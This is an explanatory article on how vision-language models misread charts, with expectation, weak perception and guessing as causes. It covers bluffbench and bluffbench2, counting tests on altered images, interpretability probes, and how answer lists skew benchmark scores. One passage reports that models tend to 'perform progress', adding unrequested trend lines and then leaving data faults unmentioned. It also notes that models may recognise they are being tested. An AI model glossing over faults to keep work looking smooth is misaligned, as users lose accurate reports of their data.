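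The 73 percent score for Claude Fable 5 includes answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs classifiers that detect requests about biology and certain other sensitive subjects, and sends those requests to Opus 4.8. According to Couch and Altman, nearly all the failed items had triggered the biology classifier, so Opus 4.8 had answered them. A table of flower measurements like iris might trigger that classifier. The score therefore probably understates what Fable 5 can do with these plots, but it fairly measures what a customer would have received.

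The same filters affect other tests. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored 93 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 56 percent when the testers counted each refusal as a failure.

Couch and Altman have reservations about the rise. Their test is artificially simple, with no system prompt, a single tool and a question about the plot in the first message. An assistant in real use may have tens of thousands of tokens of instructions and draw its hundredth plot late in a long session. The test and the articles about it have also been public since November 2025, so newer models may have learned from them or may recognise that they are being tested.

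Follow-up work makes memorisation a less likely explanation. In July 2026, Posit reported that the original trick mostly failed to fool current models, even in longer, messier sessions. The team also reversed the trick by telling the model to transform the data and then secretly undoing the change, so that the plot showed the ordinary relationship. The models reliably pointed out that the transformation seemed to have had no effect. A model that had only learned to expect reversed slopes from bluffbench would have had no reason to get this right. Current models still miss subtle flaws, such as a few values filled in along a straight line. The best score on bluffbench2, a successor built around these flaws, was 16 percent.

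That July finding seems to conflict with what Couch and Altman wrote the month before, that even the best models still struggled with counterintuitive patterns in long and messy conversations. They may have meant the subtle flaws. If so, the two statements agree, and the strongest models have largely stopped making the persistent errors seen in 2025 over obvious, well-known relationships.

The software around a model may also help. On the invented data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored higher inside Posit Assistant than in the bare test set-up, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 did about equally well in both. Couch and Altman credit the assistant's extensive instructions about correctness but have not isolated which of them matter. Posit has a commercial interest in the result because it makes the assistant and sells a $20-a-month subscription that supplies it with models. The code that assembles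 the instructions is not open source, so this comparison is harder for outsiders to repeat than the rest of bluffbench. But the same team has also published many results unfavorable to its product, including the failure of nearly everything it tried in 2025.

### Extra legs and changed labels

This problem also occurs with images other than charts. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered familiar pictures and asked models to count. They gave dogs a fifth leg and birds a third, added a stripe to the Adidas logo, changed the number of stars on flags, and removed pieces from chessboards. The questions were neutral, for example "How many legs does this animal have?" They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

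All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17 percent, and 76 percent of their answers matched the usual count or other expected answer. Accuracy on animal legs was 2 percent. The overall average slightly overstates the models' performance, because one of the seven tasks used optical illusions with two possible answers, where guessing would be right about half the time. Average accuracy on the other six tasks was 11 percent.

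The perfect score on unaltered pictures confirms that the models recognised the subjects, but it doesn't show that they could count the legs, since a model that never looked at a dog's legs would still correctly answer "four". The neutral plots in bluffbench are a better control because a model can't infer which way the points slope from a variable called x.

Other results in the study do suggest that expectation influences the answers. When the researchers removed or changed the background that made a subject recognisable, accuracy rose to 38 percent and the share of expected answers fell from 76 to 35 percent. Writing the subject's name on the altered image, such as "Adidas" above a four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points. For leg counting, a simple classifier trained on the output of vision encoders could recover the right answer 95 percent of the time, so the output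 of at least some encoders contains the information needed. Still, 38 percent is low, and weak counting may well explain much of the remaining error. Two models trained specifically to count averaged 36 percent on the altered images, about twice the average of the five larger models.

As with bluffbench, instructions helped very little. Asking the models to check their answers, or to rely only on the image, produced marginal gains. Longer reasoning also helped slightly, with accuracy on some of the questions rising to about 40 percent as the models used more reasoning tokens, and then declining.

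In a task that required no outside knowledge, Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell, and asked models about that cell. The models were right 22 percent of the time, and 43 percent of their answers gave the number that would have fit the pattern. An expectation can evidently come from the rest of the image as well as from training. On a scatter plot, the equivalent mistake would be to extend the trend of most of the points to a region where the points don't follow it.

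In a more recent experiment, *Same Chart, Different Story*, Rahman, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed the expectation while keeping the chart the same. They collected 820 real charts that give no information about social groups and asked 12 models to interpret each one twice, with the prompt naming a different group each time. For example, given a chart of youth unemployment, GPT-4o described the decline after 2007 as "substantial improvement" when the prompt referred to White youth, but as a "lack of meaningful progress" when it referred to Black youth.

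To measure such shifts, the researchers masked the group names in both answers, converted the answers into vectors that represent their meaning, and computed the distance between the vectors. On a scale where 0 means the same content, GPT-5's distance averaged 0.21 for race and 0.22 for religion. Claude 4 Sonnet's averaged 0.02 for race and 0.25 for religion.

These distances may partly reflect random variation in wording. A model may answer the same prompt differently on a second try, and the study's total of 155,484 responses equals exactly one answer per model to each prompt, so there are no repeats to measure that variation. Claude's distance of 0.02 for race suggests that the variation can be very small, so its result for religion is hard to dismiss as chance. The distances also don't show whether either answer is unsupported. Unemployment can be high and improving at once, for example,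 so two descriptions may differ because each emphasises a different true feature of the line.

Answers to a separate question in the study come closer to unsupported claims. The models had to say which of two groups a chart described, or decline to choose. The charts gave no basis for choosing, but GPT-4o treated the direction of the trend as evidence. It picked the low-income group for 87 percent of charts with an unfavourable trend and 59 percent of those with a favourable one.

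### People's estimates shift too

Couch called the models' behaviour "so unlike humans", arguing that a person who saw a surprising plot would probably investigate it. But beliefs also influence how people read scatter plots. *Seeing What You Believe or Believing What You See?* (Xiong, Stokes and colleagues, 2022) compares how people read the same points under neutral and meaningful labels, a comparison that bluffbench lacks.

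Participants recruited online first learned to estimate correlations, with worked examples and feedback. They then used a slider from 0 to 1 to judge four scatter plots with axes labelled X and Y, two with a correlation of 0.4 and two with 0.6. After an unrelated task, they judged the same four plots again with real variable names. Many people have views about two of the pairs, gun ownership with violent crime and environmental regulation with air quality. The other two pairs were implausible, such as the number of lawyers with annual rainfall. Participants also rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they believed that the variables in each pair rise together. The 295 people in one experiment gave these ratings at the end, and the 300 in another gave them at the start.

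With neutral labels, the estimates were accurate, averaging between 0.38 and 0.42 for the 0.4 plots. With real names, the estimates moved towards what each person believed. Xiong and colleagues put the shift at about 0.1, so a correlation of 0.5 would look like 0.6 to a firm believer and 0.4 to a firm doubter. A control group of 153 people judged the plots twice with only letters as labels, and their second estimates differed significantly from those made with real names, so repetition and elapsed time don't explain the effect.

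The evidence for the downward shift is stronger. Under real names, the average estimate fell by roughly 0.07 to 0.13 for two of the four plots in each experiment, and no plot's average rose by more than 0.03. The fitted models imply a slightly smaller effect than the headline figure of 0.1 in each direction. Each step on the belief scale added around 0.024 to the estimate, which makes the difference between the two ends of the scale about 0.14 rather than 0.2.

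Xiong and colleagues suggest that this could happen because people pay more attention to the dots that fit their belief and discount the rest, or because they have a range of plausible values in mind and report one from the upper or lower end. In both cases, the estimate starts from the plot and belief only adjusts it. The horsepower answers from 2025 did not start from the plot, since they stayed the same when the data were reversed. A model that calls a correlation of +0.78 strongly negative is off by about 1.5, many times the shift in people's estimates.

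The two experiments can't support a direct ranking of people and models, though. Every plot Xiong and colleagues used sloped upward, and the slider stopped at zero, so participants couldn't report a reversed relationship. Couch and Altman expect any data scientist to score close to 100 percent on bluffbench, which seems likely for the horsepower plot, but they give no scores for people.

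## Do models fail to see the pattern or fail to report it?

A model that describes a rising cloud of points as falling may have misread the plot, or it may have detected the rise but reported the trend that the variable names suggested. The first problem requires better vision, while the second requires the model to give the plot more weight.

The two explanations predict different errors. If a model's expectations override what it sees, neutral labels such as x and y should restore accuracy, and most wrong answers should match the expected relationship. If the model has trouble seeing the pattern, errors should become more common as the pattern gets fainter, whatever the labels are, and they need not favour the expected relationship.

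### Obvious patterns

In January 2026, Altman and Couch judged that the failures on bluffbench were "not a vision problem", mainly because models did well on the neutrally labelled plots. They also checked whether writing the plotting code had helped the models. When given only the finished image, Claude Opus 4.5 described every neutral plot correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 scored within three points of their earlier results.

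These plots showed simple relationships, such as a rise, a fall or a parabola, so they tested the first prediction but barely tested the second. A model could recognize these patterns and still miss subtler ones.

The diamonds run in which the main model contradicted a correct written description of the plot gives better support for the January reading. Counting tests also support it. *CounterCount* (2026) reports that 16 models averaged 91.6 percent on pictures of ordinary subjects but 49.5 percent when the number of parts was unusual, while people still scored near the maximum. Most of the wrong answers gave the usual number. When the researchers shifted the models' attention (the internal weighting of different parts of the input) towards the parts to be counted, the answers moved towards what the picture showed, so the models had been underusing the visual evidence they had.

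### Faint faults

By July 2026 the same team had built bluffbench2, and this time Posit blamed the errors on the models' vision. In bluffbench2, the model works as a coding agent that can run code and draw plots in an R session. The session opens with a few requests unrelated to the test, such as loading a file. The software also inserts automatic reminders like those real coding assistants receive, such as a notice that the to-do list is empty.

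Then the user asks for a plot that happens to contain a fault. A sensor may have stuck at one value, two columns may be swapped, or some rows may use different units. In one example, somebody filled in a study site's cholesterol values with estimates, which lie exactly on a straight line inside an otherwise normal cloud of points.

A model gets a full point if it mentions the fault when it presents the plot. If it doesn't, the user asks something like "what do you see in the plot?", and the model gets half a point if it mentions the fault then. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for the best score, 16 percent.

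The half points put a limit on how often these two models noticed anything. If a is the share of runs that earned a full point and b the share that earned half a point, then

$$a + \frac{b}{2} = 0.16$$

The share of runs in which the model mentioned the fault at all, a + b, must be between 16 percent (if b is 0) and 32 percent (if a is 0). So in at least 68 percent of runs, the model never mentioned the fault, even when asked directly about the plot. A model that saw every fault but reported it only when asked would have scored 50 percent.

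Posit's own argument for a vision problem is that models do report more conspicuous faults. In an earlier version of the cholesterol plot, the group of points on the line was slightly denser, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently pointed it out. A general reluctance to mention problems would have affected that version too. The comparison also shows how much the 16 percent depends on the difficulty Posit chose. Posit expects an attentive analyst to do well on the test but gives no human scores.

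The argument has a gap, because reluctance can depend on the size of the fault. A model might register a slight irregularity and treat it as not worth mentioning, as an analyst in a hurry might. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate what people can detect from how readily they report it, requires two rates. H is the share of faulty plots that the observer flags, and F is the share of clean plots that the observer flags by mistake. The ability to tell them apart is

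$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that flags 16 percent of faulty plots and 16 percent of clean ones has a d′ of 0, so it can't tell them apart at all. If it flags 16 percent of faulty plots but only 1 percent of clean ones, d′ is about 1.3. With a less cautious threshold, that model could sort an even mix of faulty and clean plots with about 75 percent accuracy. Every scored plot in bluffbench2 contains a fault, so the scores can't distinguish the two cases.

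Models do report faults when a prompt asks for them, even in charts whose misleading element has been removed. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash definitions of misleading chart elements and asked them to list any that applied, or return an empty list. On 285 charts from which the researchers had removed the misleading element, Claude listed 250 elements in total, GPT-5.2 listed 418 and Gemini listed 625. Some of these false alarms are arguable, because the most common complaint across the three models was that something was too small, which is partly a matter of opinion.

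Posit names a behavioural cause, a tendency to "perform progress" by keeping the analysis moving smoothly. Consistent with this, the models sometimes added an unrequested fitted line and confidence band to a plot, and were then substantially less likely to mention the fault.

The line may have covered the points that mattered, as could easily have happened with the cholesterol values. It may also have given the model a ready summary, so the model described the trend. Or a model may add a line mostly when it is already treating the plot as routine, and the line itself does no harm. Posit's comparison can't separate these possibilities because the models chose when to draw a line. Showing a model the same data with and without the line would separate them.

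### Can both readings be true?

The January and July findings can largely be reconciled because they concern different plots. The January plots had obvious patterns and the expectations were strong, while the July plots had faint patterns and the only expectation was that the data were in order.

Expectation and weak sight can also combine in a single answer. Statistics has a standard rule for merging two uncertain estimates, which gives more weight to the more precise one:

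$$\text{answer} = w \times \text{seen} + (1-w) \times \text{expected}, \qquad w = \frac{1/\sigma_s^2}{1/\sigma_s^2 + 1/\sigma_e^2}$$

Here σ_s is the typical error in reading the plot and σ_e is the uncertainty of the expectation. Models may not compute anything like this, but the rule shows how the two causes could interact. The table applies the rule, with invented error values, to the reversed horsepower plot, where r is +0.78 and the expected value is −0.78. With neutral labels, the expected value is 0.

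| Labels | Error in reading the plot | Uncertainty of the expectation | Weight on the plot | Reported r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horsepower, fuel efficiency | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.20 | −0.47 |
| x, y | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.96 | +0.75 |
| Horsepower, fuel efficiency | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.80 | +0.47 |

Vision is equally imperfect in the first two rows, yet one answer has the wrong sign and the other is nearly exact. A model can therefore score high under neutral labels even with fairly blurry vision. In the last row, sharper vision alone corrects the sign. Better vision could explain part of the jump in bluffbench scores that Couch and Altman reported in June 2026, even if newer models have the same expectations as before.

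The rule does not explain the diamonds run, where the evidence was stated in a clear sentence and the model still followed its expectation. For the models of 2025, expectation therefore caused errors that better vision would not have fixed. The July interpretation is probably right that the models have trouble seeing faint faults, but Posit has not ruled out that their reporting habits also contribute. A test could settle this by showing models the same fault at several strengths, under neutral and suggestive labels, with clean plots mixed in.

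### How well do current models read ordinary charts?

Seto and colleagues also measured basic chart reading. They drew 12 new charts based on a standard test for people, wrote 53 questions, and asked each model every question 120 times. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 80 percent correctly, GPT-5.2 Pro 91 percent and Gemini 3 Flash 94 percent. Claude outscored the general public on 40 of the 53 questions, and the other two did so on 47. Claude's true accuracy is probably higher, because it often explained its choice instead of replying with a single letter, and the scoring script could mark such replies wrong.

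All three models answered the question about the scatter plot's trend correctly every time. On the original test, 52 percent of people did so, and guessing would give 50 percent. When asked for the value of one point, however, Claude was right 0 percent of the time, Gemini 7 percent and GPT-5.2 33 percent, compared with 85 percent for people and 25 percent for guessing. Claude's zero may be partly due to the scoring script. Gemini scored so far below chance that it must have favoured a particular wrong answer. These figures come from only one question of each kind, but they show that a model can get the trend right without reading individual points accurately.

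Older models were less dependable on trends. In *EncQA* (2025), leading models struggled to estimate correlations from charts. GPT-4o did better on scatter plots, and OpenAI's o1 did best overall.

Models still have trouble with more difficult charts. Mercor, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, lists four models that score 92 to 95 percent on CharXiv, a public test based on charts from research papers, but about 83 percent on Mercor's extended version. The public questions may have been in the models' training data, or the new questions may be harder. Chartography, a benchmark alongside Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, covers specialist graphics such as survival curves and contour maps. Gemini 4 Argon scores 72 percent on it, GPT-6 Astra 71 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 46 percent.

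Longer inspection does not reliably help. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models on questions about scientific images and let them run code and use tools to examine the images. Gemini 4 Carbon led in early November with 64 percent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59 percent, although Claude used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Where small models lose the points

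Test scores can't show where in a model the information is lost. Tartaglini and colleagues investigated this with FUGU, a set of 3,968 questions about 768 artificial scatter plots. They examined LLaMA-3.2, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, open models from 2024 and 2025 with 7 to 14 billion parameters. These models are small and old, so the findings may not apply to those in the previous paragraphs.

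Each plot had between 1 and 16 points on a grid, each with a unique combination of colour and shape. The models had to count the points, locate one, find the distance between two, identify the highest or lowest, and give the average position. InternVL3 answered 69 percent of the questions correctly, and the other two models about 55 percent. On the counting task, accuracy fell from 100 percent with one point to 0 percent with sixteen for all three models. The plots had no meaningful variable names, so this decline looks like a problem with perception.

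The researchers then supplied the correct coordinates as text. Accuracy rose substantially for LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision, which suggests that they could do much of the arithmetic but had trouble reading the coordinates from the picture. InternVL3 already listed coordinates almost perfectly, and its accuracy changed little.

To find out where the coordinates were lost, the researchers trained linear probes. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes the vector h from one layer of the model and tries to predict a fact about the image:

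$$\hat{y} = \arg\max\,(Wh + b)$$

The probe learns the numbers W and b from examples and predicts the answer with the highest total. Researchers might train a probe on 1,200 plots to locate the red square, then test it on 400 others with combinations of coordinates that weren't in the training set. Because a probe can do so little by itself, success means that the vector already contains the square's position in an accessible form.

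Probes on the vision encoders decoded the positions with 100 percent accuracy in all three models. Inside the language model, accuracy dropped sharply for LLaVA-OneVision and never recovered. For LLaMA-3.2 it rose from layer to layer without reaching the encoder's level, and for InternVL3 it stayed fairly high. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore locate the main loss at the point where the language model takes in the encoder's vectors.

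The researchers acknowledge that a successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. A failed probe is also ambiguous, because the language model may encode the position in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Activation patching tests more directly whether a model uses the information in its image vectors. The researchers ran a model on two plots that differed in, for example, the position of one point, and asked the same question about both. They copied the encoder's vectors for the image patches around the point from the first run, pasted them into the second, and let the model finish. If the answer switched to the one the model had given for the first plot, those vectors carried information that the answer depended on.

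This always worked at the start of the encoder, as expected, because swapping vectors there amounts to editing the picture. In deeper layers, swapping only the patches around the points worked less often, and swapping the whole layer worked better than swapping either those patches or all the others. By then the relevant information had spread across the image. It stayed more concentrated in InternVL3, the most accurate of the three models, and the researchers suggest that concentrated information is easier for language models to use. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from only three models, which differ in many other ways.

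None of this explains errors about correlation. In a further experiment with 16 to 128 points per plot, the models had to judge whether r was above or below 0.5, assign a point to a cluster, choose the best-fitting type of curve, or find an outlier. Supplying the correct coordinates made them worse at all four tasks, so extracting the points can't be the only obstacle. The probes also tested for positions, not correlation.

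### Shapes with and without names

The handoff may work better for things that have names. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models which of four shapes in one image matched a marked shape in another. Some shapes were familiar, such as stars and circles, and others were random squiggles. Qwen3VL-8B, a small open model, matched 99.7 percent of the familiar shapes but only 57 percent of the squiggles. Asking it to reason step by step lowered the squiggle score to 38 percent, apparently because it invented misleading descriptions.

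The researchers also compared the model's internal vectors for the shapes directly and chose the most similar pair. This method matched 86 percent of the squiggles, far more than the model's own answers did. That figure is slightly inflated because it comes from whichever layer worked best, but the vectors clearly contained much of the information needed.

Squiggles are also harder to tell apart than stars and circles, so the missing names might not be the cause. To check, the researchers taught the smaller Qwen3VL-2B a name for each squiggle, without training it to match shapes across images. Its score rose from 29 percent to 63 percent with random strings as names, 70 percent with people's names and 86 percent with ordinary nouns such as "cup". Gemma3-4B also improved, though random strings helped it most. Some of the gain may come from practice with those particular squiggles.

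A model normally converts only its last layer's vector into a word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers to show which word each vector is closest to, which helps trace how the model processes a named shape. For a star, Gemma3-12B's early layers gave unrelated words such as "and". After about layer 30, the closest words were "triangle" and "pointed", then "star", and finally "five".

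To compare shapes, the researchers collected the words for each one and calculated how little any two sets overlapped:

$$D(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

D is 0 when two shapes produce the same words and 1 when they share none. From the fourth layer on, D was consistently higher for familiar shapes, and it rose for squiggles once Qwen3VL-2B had learned names for them. The model therefore seems to turn a shape into something close to a word before it answers, and it has less information to use when no word fits.

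The experiments did not include charts, but a similar preference could affect how models describe plots. "Positive correlation" is a stock phrase, but there is no everyday name for a few points that lie too neatly on a line inside a cloud. A model might therefore mention the correlation without mentioning the anomaly.

Shahgir and colleagues attribute the reliance on names to training rather than a fixed limit. When they trained two small models directly on 1,000 pairs of squiggle images, both scored 98.7 percent on new squiggles of similar complexity and about 99 percent on simple mazes, which they had not been trained to match. Scores fell to between 61 and 81 percent on the most complex versions.

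Tartaglini and colleagues lean the other way and suspect a limit in the architecture, because training on up to 100,000 examples raised their three models only to between 78 and 86 percent on the FUGU tasks. Matching two shapes differs from measuring positions or judging a correlation, so both groups could be right about their own tasks. But a plateau in three small models is weak evidence of a limit that more training or a larger model could not overcome.

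## What happens to accuracy when the prompt lists the permitted answers?

Suppose the points in a scatter plot form a ring. A model answers an open question about the plot with "no clear correlation", and the grader marks this wrong because the test is about shapes. When the prompt lists "ring, star, cross, wave or spiral", the same model answers "ring". It may have detected the ring both times but lacked a ready word for it the first time, as seems to happen with unnamed squiggles. Or it may have picked one of the five names at random.

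No published experiment seems to have tested models on statistical plots with both an open question, which drew a description of a distribution or correlation, and a list of permitted answers, on which they scored near chance. chi-raag asked only open questions about the gorilla data, and the follow-up question in Posit's bluffbench2 is also open. The nearest tests use block models, visual puzzles, exam questions and sound recordings. They show how a list of answers can affect a score, but not how large the effect would be for plots, although the score expected from guessing is calculated the same way for any material.

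### Guessing among listed answers

The numbers in this table are invented. In every row, the model recognises the pattern equally often with and without a list of permitted answers. When it has a list but doesn't recognise the pattern, it is equally likely to pick any of the listed answers.

| What the model can do | Plots in the test | Open question | Listed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises nothing and never gives the right name | Five shapes | 0% | 20% (five answers) |
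| Recognises nothing and calls every plot patternless | Null plots only | 100% | 25% (four answers) |
| Recognises 40% of the shapes but has no names for them | Five shapes | 0% | 52% (five answers) |
| Recognises 40% of the shapes and can name them | Five shapes | 40% | 52% (five answers) |

Listing the permitted answers appears to improve chart reading by 20 points in the top row and to make it much worse in the row for null plots. Both scores moved toward chance, one from below and the other from above, and neither model's ability to read plots changed.

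The list helps the model that has no names for the shapes. Of its 52 percent accuracy, 40 points come from shapes it recognized but couldn't name without the list, and 12 come from lucky guesses. But a model that could already name the shapes also scores 52 percent with the list, so we cannot tell from that score alone whether the list supplied missing words.

Real models don't always guess evenly among the listed answers. If none of the plots has a pattern, a model that calls every plot patternless may keep choosing "no pattern" when it is listed, and stay at 100 percent accuracy. If the list leaves that answer out, the model's accuracy falls to zero. A model may also ignore a listed answer. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) added "Unknown" as an answer to yes-or-no questions about images, and some models rarely chose it even when the image was badly degraded.

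A strong prior expectation can keep a model's score below chance. If a prompt about the reversed horsepower plot offered "positive, negative or none", a model that always chose the familiar "negative" would score 0 percent, while random guessing would average 33 percent.

### Correcting a score for guessing

If a model recognises a share s of the plots and guesses evenly among k answers on the rest, its accuracy p is

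$$p = s + \frac{1-s}{k}$$

Solving for s gives the usual correction for guessing:

$$s = \frac{p - \frac{1}{k}}{1 - \frac{1}{k}}$$

A corrected score of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. A model that gets 13 of 60 questions right with five listed answers has an accuracy p of 0.217 and a corrected score of (0.217 − 0.2)/0.8, or about 0.02.

That is close to zero, but 60 questions leave a lot of room. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion, is

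$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where n is the number of questions and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For 13 of 60 it runs from about 13 to 34 percent. After correction, the upper end is 0.17, so a model that recognises one plot in six could easily produce this result. The lower end is below zero, which just means below chance. "Near chance" in a small test is therefore weak evidence that a model sees nothing.

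The interval also assumes that the answers are independent, which they often aren't. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) reports how often models gave the right direction for symbols on eye charts. GPT's accuracy in its fast mode was 97.0 percent, with a Wilson interval of 96.6 to 97.3. Each chart contributed 61 symbols, and a model that loses its place in a row may get many of them wrong together, so the interval is probably too narrow. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling whole videos instead of single questions. A study of plots could resample whole plots in the same way.

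A confusion table compares the correct answers with the answers given, and can show patterns of error that the total score does not. This invented table also has 13 correct answers out of 60.

| Shape in the plot | "Ring" | "Star" | "Cross" | "Wave" | "Spiral" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | **10** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Star | 10 | **1** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross | 9 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 |
| Wave | 10 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
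| Spiral | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **0** |

The model answered "ring" for 10 of the 12 plots that contained rings and for 40 of the 48 that didn't, which is 83 percent in both cases. Its "ring" answers therefore give no information about whether a plot contains a ring. If the test had contained 40 rings and 5 of each other shape, the model would have scored above 50 percent by answering "ring" at the same rate.

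The correction assumes that a model guesses at random, with every answer equally likely, but a model can also guess from the variable names. *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (2026) allows for this with a chart test whose questions include one answer that matches the chart, another that matches real-world facts, and distractors that match neither. The scoring uses the distractors to estimate how many of the model's other answers are lucky guesses. A model that picks the factual answer is then identified as relying on its knowledge, whereas an ordinary test would only mark the answer wrong.

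### The same images with and without a list

The closest test of the two question types comes from BedBench, a set of tasks about three-dimensional objects in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026). In one task, a model receives two views of an object built from 10 to 15 cubes and must count the cubes. The researchers asked 12 open-weight models for the number directly, then asked again with five numbers to choose from. Average accuracy was 39 points higher with the list, and one model gained 57.8 points.

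Random guessing can't account for a gain that large. By the formula above, guessing from a list of five can add at most 20 points, and only to a model that starts at zero. The researchers had deliberately put the right number in the middle of every list. When they removed the images, one of the models, Gemma4-31B, chose the third answer for every object and scored 100 percent.

For that result, the correction for guessing gives (1 − 0.2)/0.8 = 1, a perfect score for a model that had no image. The formula doesn't account for a layout that gives the answer away. Shuffling the list would have removed this clue, and the researchers did shuffle it in the tasks that were multiple-choice from the start. They didn't shuffle it in the cube task, so we can't tell how many of the 39 points came from listing the answers and how many came from the position of the right one.

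Removing the image is the more general check, and it also exposes lucky guesses on open questions. Researchers usually set the chance level for these questions at zero, as *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (2025) does for free-text questions about charts. But without images, three models tested on BedBench answered "3" to every question about how many floors of an object were visible, and were right 43 percent of the time. Similarly, if most plots in a test slope upward, a model that answers "a moderate positive correlation" to an open question about correlation will often be marked correct without seeing the plot.

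The content of the listed answers can give away the correct one as much as their position can. *See or Recall* (2025) describes a line-chart question on which GPT-4o scored 90 percent with both the chart and its context removed. The answers were ranges of numbers, and GPT-4o's stated reason for its choice was that the range covered two of the others. This is only one question, so it is weak evidence about chart tests in general. For video, though, *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* reports that models kept about half of their multiple-choice accuracy without the video. Part of that half is ordinary guessing, and the rest presumably comes from clues in the questions and answers.

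*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports that neutral changes to the answer list, such as different option labels or separators, caused large shifts in accuracy on questions about images and often reversed the ranking of models. These shifts occurred even when the scoring cancelled out the effect of answer order. A gain of a few points from listing the answers may therefore come from the list's formatting. In the same study, multiple-choice scores correlated only weakly to moderately with scores on open questions.

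### Missing words or fewer candidates?

Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2024), in *Bongard in Wonderland*, come closer to separating the two effects a list can have. They used 100 puzzles by Mikhail Bongard, each with six simple drawings on the left and six on the right. The drawings on one side share a property that those on the other lack, such as shapes positioned to the right rather than to the left. They first asked eight models from 2024 to state the rule in their own words. They then gave the models the rules for all 100 puzzles and asked them to pick the right one, and finally cut the list to ten.

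| Model | Open question | 100 listed rules | 10 listed rules | 10 rules, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 43% | 57% | 91% | 0.90 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 37% | 80% | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 23% | 68% | 0.64 |
| Qwen2VL-72B | 14% | 11% | 66% | 0.62 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 7% | 6% | 37% | 0.30 |

The list of 100 rules contains every term a model could need, and random guessing from it would be right only 1 percent of the time. The list helped o1 considerably and Claude a little. GPT-4o, Qwen2VL and LLaVA-OneVision did no better than with the open question, so a lack of vocabulary was probably not their main problem, unless the length of the list cancelled out the benefit.

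Cutting the list to ten rules helped every model a great deal. Guessing explains at most 10 points of each score, so nearly all of the improvement depended on something in the pictures or in the rules themselves. But the models may not have identified the rules. Wüst and colleagues ask whether the gain comes merely from easier elimination, and a simple example supports this concern. Suppose a model has only a vague impression of a puzzle, enough to exclude four-fifths of the rules on any list. A guess among the remaining rules is right 50 percent of the time when the list has ten rules, because two remain, and 5 percent of the time when it has 100, because 20 remain. After correction for guessing, the scores are 0.44 and 0.04, even though the model's impression is equally vague in both cases.

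Partial recognition of a plot's shape may be all that an analyst needs. A model that detects that the points form some closed curve has found something important, even if it can't distinguish a ring from an ellipse. But its score when given a short list of answers doesn't measure the share of shapes it could have reported without the list.

The design would be fairly easy to apply to plots. A glossary of 50 patterns, of which only five occur in the test, would supply the words while keeping the accuracy of blind guessing at 2 percent. If a model that answers "no clear correlation" to the open question starts to choose "ring" for rings and not for stars, it had failed because it lacked the word. If it improves only when the list shrinks to five, supplying the words was not enough to correct its answers.

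### More options, lower scores

Longer lists of permitted answers usually lower accuracy, and researchers often take this as proof that the test has become harder. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) increased the number of answers from about four to about ten in *MMMU-Pro*, on 1,730 college-level questions with images, including charts. *MMAU-Pro* (2025) reports a similar comparison for 177 questions about audio, with three and then ten answers. The last two columns show accuracy corrected for guessing, using each source's chance levels (24.9 and 12.8 percent for MMMU-Pro, 33.3 and 10 percent for MMAU-Pro).

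| Test and model | Fewer answers | More answers | Fewer, corrected | More, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-4o | 64.7% | 54.0% | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| MMMU-Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 55.0% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-4o mini | 55.3% | 39.9% | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro, Qwen2-VL-2B | 34.8% | 25.3% | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| MMAU-Pro, Audio Flamingo 3 | 51.4% | 37.8% | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| MMAU-Pro, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 43.5% | 38.9% | 0.15 | 0.32 |

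The corrected score does not fall for either audio model or for the small Qwen2-VL-2B. Their raw scores fell by up to 13.6 points, but losing lucky guesses is enough to explain the drop. With only 177 questions, the rise in Audio Flamingo 3's corrected score is well within chance. The larger rise for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B may mean that it didn't guess evenly among three answers.

The stronger models' scores on MMMU-Pro fell further than fewer lucky guesses would explain. If that had been the only change, GPT-4o would have scored about 59 percent with the longer lists, but it scored 54. The added answers may account for the difference. GPT-4o generated them, Claude 3.5 filtered them and people reviewed them in two rounds, so they were probably plausible enough to lead a model to the wrong choice when it could only partly work out the answer.

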